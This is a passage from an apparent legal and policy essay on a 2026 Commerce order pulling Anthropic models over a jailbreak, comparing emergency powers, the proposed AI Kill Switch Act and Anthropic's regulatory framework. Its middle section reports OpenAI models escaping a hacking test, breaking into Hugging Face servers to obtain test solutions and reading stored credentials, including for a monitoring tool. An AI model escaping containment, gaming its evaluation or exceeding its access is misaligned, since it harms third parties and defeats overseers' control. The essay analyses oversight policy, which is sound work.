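On this view, an order that seems poorly supported to outsiders may still rest on good evidence, and requiring officials to give full reasons would sometimes force them to choose between losing a source and leaving a dangerous model online.

Secrecy makes mistakes more likely, though. Anthropic kept 30 days of data from both models to help it detect attacks, so it was better placed than anyone to check whether a suspicious group had an account. If the suspicion was correct, the company could have closed that account and left everyone else's open. The argument also applies only to secret evidence, and Amazon's report was a private company's research that Anthropic had apparently seen.

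Courts have found ways to protect secrets while still requiring the government to explain itself. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the government could withhold its classified evidence but had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. A judge can also read classified material in private. This is a poor substitute for showing it to the company, because a judge may miss a technical mistake that an engineer would notice, but it makes unsupported claims riskier for officials.

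The government may make security claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the families of civilians killed in it, because the plane had been testing secret equipment. When relatives obtained the declassified report decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect details of the plane itself. The justices had accepted the claim without reading the report, so they couldn't check whether the report supported it.

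### Officials may see threats that judges and companies miss

American courts often defer to the executive on national security, and government lawyers usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) to support that deference. Thomas Egan lost his job at a repair base for nuclear submarines after the Navy denied him a security clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions. The Supreme Court held that the civil service board hearing his appeal could not review the merits of the denial. The Court reasoned that granting a clearance requires a "predictive judgment" about what a person might do, and that an outside body without expertise cannot determine how much risk of error is acceptable. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court added that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its view of a threat.

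A decision to cut off a model also depends on a prediction. Nobody can prove in advance that a jailbreak will lead to an attack on a power grid, and if officials must wait for proof, they will act too late. A developer loses money while its model is offline, so it has a reason to underrate the danger. Officials may also know which foreign groups are looking for such a tool and which American systems would be easy targets.

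But *Egan* fits a ban on the government's own use of a model better than a withdrawal order. The case concerned a security clearance, which gives someone access to the government's secrets, and the Court stressed that nobody has a right to one. Fable 5 belonged to Anthropic, which was selling it to the public. The Navy also gave Egan its reasons and let him respond before it decided, which is more process than Anthropic received. And the Court made an exception for cases where Congress has "specifically" provided otherwise. Congress attached conditions to controls on emerging technologies, although it also exempted export controls from most judicial review, which helps the government. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims despite a statute that gave the agency's director very broad discretion over firing.

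Deference also assumes that experts made the decision. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the White House science office all took part in technical discussions with Anthropic. Those discussions followed the order, which Commerce had issued without interagency review. If the NSA was pressing for controls before the launch, Lutnick may have had expert advice that he did not mention. A short written assessment from the agency, even a classified one, would have given a court something definite to defer to.

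### Fixed rules go out of date, and companies can exploit them

Congress takes years to pass a law, while AI developers release new models every few months. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a capable model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones after training on far less computing power than the threshold. An official with discretion can consider what a model does as well as how much computing power was used to train it.

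Rules can be written to adapt, however. The Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best model anyone could freely download, so its scope would have shifted as open models improved. In June, officials had an unwritten threshold. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. An unwritten threshold can go out of date as quickly as a published one, and developers can't know when officials change it. The policy as a whole was also hard to follow. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that, in about a month, Trump postponed one executive order on AI releases and signed a weaker one that barred mandatory licensing, and his administration imposed what critics called a licence on Anthropic.

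A company can also use a known procedure to delay. It can demand documents, ask for extensions and seek an injunction while the model keeps earning money. It might also design a release to fall just below the published trigger. These tactics are a good argument against requiring a long hearing before any order. They are a much weaker argument against a hearing held while the order is in force, because the company then wants a quick decision and the government loses little by waiting. Without a procedure, the government can delay as long as it likes. In June, Lutnick had no deadline for deciding whether Anthropic had done enough, and Fable 5 stayed offline while the talks went on.

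### Retaliation and favouritism

Discretion is dangerous if officials use it to punish companies they dislike or protect those they favour. The administration had disliked Anthropic for some time before the June order. Sacks accused it of "fearmongering" in the autumn of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February, Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Hegseth told Congress on April 30 that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). After the order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

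In August, the federal court in California found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were retaliation. Calvert (2026) treats that ruling as a warning about officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media, in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. The ruling makes it easier to believe that officials had a similar motive in June. But it concerned Hegseth's department, and Lutnick signed the June letter. Hegseth's post shows that he approved of the order, but not that he caused it.

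Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. Some reporting supports his account. Gizmodo described relations as gradually becoming less adversarial before the launch. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. That would explain why officials paid close attention to the release, even if they held no grudge.

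The treatment of other companies is the most disputed evidence. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic and the official could both be right, because Anthropic was referring to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and the official to what the underlying model could do without safeguards. Commerce had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently if it feared that the jailbreak opened up all of those abilities, but if it objected only to what the researchers had demonstrated, it needed to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online.

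American courts have a method for deciding whether a hidden motive makes a government decision unlawful. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about racial discrimination, the Supreme Court listed signs of such a motive, including the background to a decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time. That same year, in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a case about punishment for speech, it held that the government can still win if it shows that it would have made the same decision anyway. An official who dislikes a company can therefore still lawfully act against it, as long as the threat would have led to the same order against a company he liked.

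By these tests, the background and the unusual procedure count against the administration. The events leading up to the order count in its favour, since the warning came from outside the government and from one of Anthropic's own investors. So do the publicly known terms of the models' return, which concerned the jailbreak and future releases. A demand from Commerce that Anthropic drop its lawsuit against the Pentagon would have been strong evidence of a political motive. Anthropic went on to win in California, and Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" on September 2, within days of that ruling, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 also suggests that its concern extended beyond one company, although the request followed two weeks of complaints about unequal treatment.

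Officials' own words are harder to interpret. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," Lutnick said in the same interview. *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic as National Security Threat* (Burg, 2026) reports that on June 19 Trump said of Anthropic that "we didn't like what they were doing", and that it was no longer a threat to national security but might have been "a week ago". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for 11 more days. Trump was answering a question about the company and Amodei, not about the models, so he did not contradict his commerce secretary. But both men seem to have judged the danger partly by how cooperative Anthropic was. That may be sensible if a cooperative company fixes problems faster, but officials whose aim was obedience would also talk this way.

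The June case cannot show whether the administration was worried about a jailbreak or wanted to discipline Anthropic. Anthropic both fixed the jailbreak and gave in during the same two and a half weeks, so either motive would explain why the administration lifted the order when it did. Most of what is known about the decision comes from people with a stake in it, talking to reporters or posting online. Far better evidence would be internal messages from before the letter, an expert assessment dated June 12 or earlier, or a second case in which a company on good terms with the White House had a similar jailbreak.

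The people who inform officials can also introduce favouritism. Trump told Axios (2026) that it was "a competitor and a part owner that turned Anthropic in". Amazon may have acted purely out of concern, and its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet. But if a chief executive can get a rival's product taken off the market within a day by phoning officials, other companies will notice that they could try the same.

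Posner and Vermeule answer the fear of abuse in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) by arguing that politics restrains modern presidents more effectively than law does, because a president who loses public trust soon finds it hard to govern. The events of June are a fairly good example. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts protested within two days. Members of Congress demanded answers, and Lutnick withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it. But Anthropic had allies across the industry and hundreds of millions of users. A small developer that received the same letter could not count on a similar protest, and might run out of money before anyone in Washington took an interest.

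## The case for an emergency order first and a hearing soon after

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after Lutnick withdrew the order against Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident gave Congress a reason to want an emergency power. People who favour an emergency order with later review want officials to be able to stop something like this within hours, under a definition of an emergency that Congress has set in advance. Amodei attached a similar condition to his support for a power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

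### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving them ExploitGym, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

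The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report. They also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched earlier in July, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

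OpenAI could have stopped the test sooner. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen models reach the internet without permission. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The June 27 decision is a good argument for letting someone outside the company intervene, since people running a test may be slow to see that it has become an emergency. But an emergency power is of little use unless the government learns of the emergency while it is still going on. There is no sign that anyone in government knew about the alert, so officials would have had no reason to act. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers before it knew whose models were responsible.

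### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The sponsors presented it as an answer to both the OpenAI incident and the June order, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lieu's copy of the text is dated July 13, so he had a draft before OpenAI's disclosure, which may be why the bill fits the July incident badly.

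The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 was released three days before Commerce acted and had earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would cover Anthropic only if "such technology" includes its older Claude models. A start-up whose first product was dangerous would not be covered. The secretary of homeland security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and those updates could close the gap.

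Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

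The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. But the general definition is much broader, and would also cover a customer service agent that starts giving refunds to improve its ratings, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main protection against a shutdown in such a case is a requirement that the secretary's order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

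In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. An official who learned on Monday that criminals would probably use a model to attack a hospital on Tuesday could not rely on the bill to stop them. The bill mentions credible risk only among the factors for the secretary to consider when requiring companies to build shutdown controls, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

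The bill would therefore have given little help in June. The government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, and a model that follows a malicious user's instructions has not obviously escaped anyone's control. Officials had also reported no deaths or damage. The July breach may also have fallen outside the bill, which excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The department could reasonably argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the exclusion ended when the models got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would have said that the test was still running.

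The secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but can issue an order without any other official's agreement. Even so, the secretary has to do more than Lutnick had to in June.

An order could require a company to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut down the whole system. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and logs, confirm that it had complied, and tell users about the order and its effect on them "to the extent practicable". The secretary would have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

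A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Access to the court would be a gain for developers, because Congress has exempted export controls from most judicial review. But the bill sets no standard of proof and no expiry date for an order, and it does not require the secretary to show the company any evidence.

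A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the larger fine is about 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. The secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the company would get no hearing on the shutdown itself.

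The bill also gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after they learn of it, which is slow for a law about emergencies. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), so the department might not have heard of the breach until well after it ended. The testing exclusion applies to the reporting duty too, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

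### Where the bill stands, and the objections to it

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It had 12 cosponsors by late October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next session, but Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September the Senate blocked a Republican's bill that would also have required developers to build in a shutdown mechanism.

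Opponents say a compulsory off switch is itself a security risk. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way in. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in the access mechanism. The article argues that banks, power grids and water systems will depend on AI agents, and that an attacker who took control of the switch could take them all offline.

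The comparison is imperfect, as the article partly concedes. The Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, whereas under this bill the company would operate the controls and the government would send it an order. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did in June within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The risk does grow if companies build a single, standard set of controls to satisfy the department's rules. In July, OpenAI's models read 956 stored secrets on the company's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, so an intruder or a model could plausibly reach a shutdown control too. This seems a reason to set security requirements for the controls, which the bill does not do, rather than to reject the controls altogether.

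Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July incident only partly supports his objection, because the models did take over other people's computers, although OpenAI and Hugging Face could still stop them. Monitoring produced an alert, but the staff misjudged it. An order from outside could correct such a mistake only if the alert reached someone outside. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) also raises the concerns that the government would still depend on companies to cooperate and that future models might learn to bypass a switch.

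### Emergency powers over drugs, food and aircraft

American officials can already shut businesses down first and hear from them afterwards. Congress has usually attached conditions, which vary a good deal.

| Power | Trigger | Who signs | First hearing or ruling | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | Ruling within 5 days of a petition; silence is a refusal | None stated |
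| Suspension of a drug registration, 21 U.S.C. 824(d) | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, for the attorney general | No fixed deadline for the hearing | Substantial likelihood of an immediate threat |
| Food recall, 21 U.S.C. 350l | Unsafe food that will cause serious harm or death | Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, for the recall itself | Informal hearing within 2 days of the order to stop distribution | Reasonable probability |
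| Emergency order on an aviation certificate, 49 U.S.C. 44709 | Air safety requires immediate effect | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a petition; whole appeal within 60 days | Preponderance of the evidence at the full appeal |

Doctors, pharmacies and drug distributors need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to handle controlled substances. If the DEA finds an imminent danger, it can suspend a registration on the day it starts proceedings to revoke it. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of imminent danger to a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse if the registration stays in force. The DEA's chief administrative law judge complained in a 2017 article that this made it almost impossible to suspend a distributor. A distributor ships pills to a pharmacy,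 and the harm comes later, through other people. Harm from an AI model may be delayed in much the same way, since weeks may pass between a jailbreak and an attack. If Congress copied the drug standard, officials might rarely be able to use it against a model.

A judge can enforce the standard. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) applied it to a pharmacy that the DEA had suspended without a prior hearing, and lifted the suspension because the agency had not shown an immediate threat. A business that does not go to court can stay suspended for a long time, because the suspension lasts until the whole case is over, including any judicial review. The business does usually learn what the government thinks it did, though. CustomsMobile's *Suspension pending final order* reproduces a parallel rule for sellers of certain chemicals, which requires the suspension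 order to state the agency's findings. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no findings about the models.

Food law is faster, and gives the company a chance to act first. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a reasonable probability that a food is unsafe and will cause serious harm, it must first invite the company to withdraw the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution at once, but must offer an informal hearing within two days. Only then can the commissioner order a recall, and Congress barred the commissioner from delegating that decision. The FDA first went through all these steps in 2018, over supplements contaminated with salmonella, and took only a few days. In June, a two-day deadline would have required a hearing by Sunday the 14th, and Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by then.

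Congress gave the health secretary a similar power over controlled substances. It requires the same "reasonable probability" of serious harm, as Counsel Stack's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* shows, but allows 10 days for the hearing. According to PolicyRisk, the secretary may not require a recall if recalling the drug would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. A similar rule for AI would at least have made officials weigh the harm to cybersecurity defenders before the models became unavailable in June.

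Aviation law has the strongest review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate if it declares an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to petition the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which must rule within five days on whether an emergency exists. If the board finds none, the order is on hold while the appeal continues, and the board must decide that appeal within 60 days of its filing.

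The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same three numbers, with very different effects. The official who issued the order also makes the five-day ruling, and the company has 60 days to go to court, which has no deadline to rule. The sponsors seem to have borrowed the timetable without the independent board that makes it useful.

Aviation's quick review, however, covers only actions against certificates, such as a pilot's. When the FAA grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States in March 2019, it used a different emergency power, and orders under that power can be challenged only through the ordinary court process. Grounding one type of aircraft is arguably closer to banning one AI model than suspending a pilot is.

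### When the Constitution allows action before a hearing

The Supreme Court has long let officials seize property or close a business before a hearing when the public is in danger. *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908) began when city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The storage company refused to hand them over, and the city blocked its deliveries. The company argued that there was no emergency because it could have kept the poultry frozen until a hearing. The Court let the city go ahead, reasoning that the food might be sold in the meantime and that the owner could sue afterwards. The inspectors' opinion would not bind the court there, and the officials would have to pay if the poultry turned out to be fit to eat. Federal officials today have broad immunity from such suits, so an AI developer could not count on recovering damages that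 way.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), coal companies challenged a law that let federal inspectors stop a mine immediately. The Court upheld it, partly because Congress had limited the inspectors' discretion by defining the danger that justified an order. An operator could also ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order that stopped mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing. The companies pointed to orders that inspectors had issued by mistake. The Court answered that mistakes occur in any regulatory programme, and that the question was whether the procedure could correct them.

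In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for lying to the agency. The statute allowed up to 30 days for a hearing and 60 more for a ruling. The Supreme Court accepted a delay of up to 90 days, mainly because the indictment gave "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause, and the bank's depositors needed protection while the agency investigated.

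A hearing held after the government acts satisfies due process only if it comes soon enough. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The suspension was for 15 days, about as long as Anthropic's models were offline. The Supreme Court agreed that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee him one before the 15 days ran out.

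Under these cases, the government can act before holding a hearing if the public interest is urgent, there is some reason to trust the initial decision, and a hearing follows soon enough to matter. They apply a broader balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which courts weigh the private interest and the risk of error against the government's needs. The June order is fairly strong on urgency, if officials believed what they said about the jailbreak. Amazon's report gave them some outside support, though a company's research is much weaker assurance than a grand jury's finding. The order is weakest on the later hearing, because Anthropic had no right to one. Still, the government would not necessarily have lost, because judges demand less of it in national security cases, and none of these four cases involved national security.

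The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials a stronger legal position. It defines the trigger, however loosely, and its five-day period is far shorter than the 90 days in *Mallen*. But the secretary can deny a petition by ignoring it, which makes the process easier to challenge. A judge might accept this because the company can still go to the D.C. Circuit, but the court has no deadline, so its ruling could come months after customers had left.

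### The June order under the aviation rules

If Congress had applied the aviation procedure to frontier models, with Commerce in the FAA's place and an independent board to hear appeals, Commerce could still have acted on Friday, June 12, and Fable 5 would still have gone offline that evening. But the order would have had to explain what Anthropic's model had done and why this was an emergency. Anthropic would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Sunday, June 14, to petition the board. If it had petitioned at the deadline, the board would have had to rule by Friday, June 19. If the board had found no emergency, Fable 5 could have come back that day, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the controls. And if Anthropic had filed its full appeal with the petition, the board would have had to decide it by August 13, with Commerce bearing the burden of proof.

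The ruling on June 19 would have depended heavily on what Commerce wrote. In these quick reviews, the transport board's judges have traditionally assumed that the FAA's factual claims are true and asked only whether they amount to an emergency. If Commerce had alleged that the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, a judge who assumed this was true would have left the order in place, and Anthropic would have had to wait for the full appeal to prove otherwise. If Commerce had alleged only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, Anthropic could have raised its comparison with GPT-5.5 straight away. A five-day review works well for catching an order that states no emergency, but it is much less useful in a technical dispute unless the reviewers can run tests or call on someone who can.

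Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the first dates would have been the same, assuming the jailbreak counted as a covered incident. Anthropic would have petitioned by June 14, and the homeland security secretary would have had until June 19 to answer. If the secretary said nothing, the order would have stood.

An administration could adopt a faster and fairer procedure without waiting for Congress, for example by promising a hearing within two days of any order. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* favours quick executive measures of some kind, but it also recommends legislation because a later administration could undo those measures just as easily. The legislation would also have to address the existing export-control power. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a section to the Homeland Security Act without changing the export-control law. If the bill's trigger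 did not apply, or officials wanted to avoid the D.C. Circuit, they could still ask Commerce to send another "is informed" letter.

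## The case for a statute with published standards and a hearing before the order

On June 10, 2026, two days before Commerce sent its letter, Anthropic published a proposal for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models, including Anthropic's own. The order that then cut off access to two of its models followed almost none of the steps Anthropic had proposed. On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

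Supporters of this approach want Congress to specify in advance when the government may withdraw a model, and they want officials to hear the developer before an order takes effect. The AI Kill Switch Act also defines a trigger in advance, but it lets the homeland security secretary act before hearing the developer. The strictest version of this approach would require officials to persuade a judge before taking any action against a model.

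### Rules that a developer can read in advance

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a rule-of-law argument against the order on June 13. In its view, people should be able to find out which rules bind them and adjust their conduct before anyone enforces those rules. Officials should act only where they have clear authority and should treat like cases alike. Cato argued that the June order fell short on every count. The public learned of it from Anthropic rather than the government, and AI companies had not planned for export controls on a chatbot. The legal basis was doubtful, and other companies with models that were good at hacking had received no letter.

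The complaint about surprise can be overstated, since Lutnick did not punish anyone for past exports and businesses often face rules they did not expect. But Anthropic had no standard to comply with. It had told officials about the launch, and no published rule specified which test result would lead to a shutdown.

The post's author and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had argued earlier that the rule of law suffers when the executive improvises its governance of AI, and also when private companies govern AI alone. That criticism applies to Anthropic too, because it alone had chosen which organisations could use Mythos 5.

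Some opponents of AI regulation also objected to the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who disagree with Anthropic's approach to regulation, warned that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. There is little sign of a lasting slowdown so far. OpenAI did restrict GPT-5.6 in late June, but at the government's request, and it launched the model in July. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) makes the more easily supported complaint that the administration stripped away AI oversight in January 2025 and was resorting to drastic powers by June 2026, with no coherent strategy connecting the two.

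On June 14, cybersecurity professionals protested in an open letter on behalf of defenders who had lost access to the models. A hearing between Commerce and Anthropic would not necessarily have helped those defenders, because neither side represents a hospital's security team. A statute would have to require the decision-maker to consider users as well.

### Anthropic's framework of June 10

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes to cover only large developers, defined as those that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which a test based only on revenue would miss.

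The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, but DeepSeek's January 2025 model would still have fallen below it. The company trained the underlying base model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, judging by the figures it published for model size and training data. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and says adding a threshold based on what a model can do may make sense.

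The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. Several states already require developers to describe their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, argues that such transparency is no longer enough. It cites an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

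Developers would test their models for the four risks, publish a summary of the results and issue a report on their overall level of risk every six months. They would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreements. Anthropic expected companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

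A government agency would review these documents and could act if it found any of the following:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

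The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model that people were already using.

Anthropic was less sure how to prevent abuse of this power, and offered Congress several protections that it could combine. One would make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would let the agency act only on the listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk. Anthropic also proposed that the agency hold all equally capable models to the same standards, and that developers have quick access to the courts.

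With all these protections in force, Commerce could hardly have acted on June 12. Amazon's researchers could not have served as the independent evaluator because Amazon owned part of Anthropic. Andy Jassy's call to the White House would have justified asking the evaluator for a new review, but not issuing an order. If the evaluator had then found a serious risk, Commerce would have had to ask whether GPT-5.5 posed the same one.

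This would protect a company from a rival with good contacts in Washington. But it would also prevent the government from acting on an intercepted message that no evaluator was allowed to see. If American intelligence did suspect that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, as one report said, the agency could not have acted on that suspicion. Congress would need to make an exception for intelligence or give some evaluators clearance to read it.

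According to The Decoder, Amodei has compared his proposal to aviation, where an aircraft must pass a technical inspection before it enters service. His framework is less strict, because developers would not need an agency's approval to release a model. Requiring approval would make the dispute over timing easier to settle. Before a model is released, the public is not exposed to it during a hearing and no customer depends on it, so waiting mainly hurts the developer. But people often discover jailbreaks only after release, as Amazon's researchers did. The Boeing 737 MAX had also passed its inspections, and the government still needed an emergency power to ground it.

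### The draft bill that would send the government to court

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill adopted court enforcement from the protections in the June framework and made it very strong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

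Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would rule on every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. In most national security cases, by contrast, judges give considerable weight to officials' predictions.

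Commerce would probably have lost such a case in June. To show that what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated could lead to a billion dollars in damage, the department would have had to prove that the jailbreak unlocked most of Mythos 5's capabilities, a claim Anthropic denied. The judge would also have had to consider the interests of users, including the signatories of the June 14 letter.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been a harder case. OpenAI's models had evaded its controls and hacked another company, which fits the draft's list of dangers. But Politico noted that none of the summer's incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Commerce would have had to prove, while the models were still outside OpenAI's control, that something much worse was about to happen.

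Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft within days. Many compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluations, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned of this in June and suggested ratings, licences and random assignment as remedies, but its draft included none of them.

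Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge must consider the harm of blocking a model but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it online. This criticism of the wording is fair but perhaps less serious than it sounds, because Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to win, so the judge would already have heard a great deal about the danger. Oddly, though, a judge might still refuse the order because of the harm to customers, even if Commerce proved that 50 people were likely to die.

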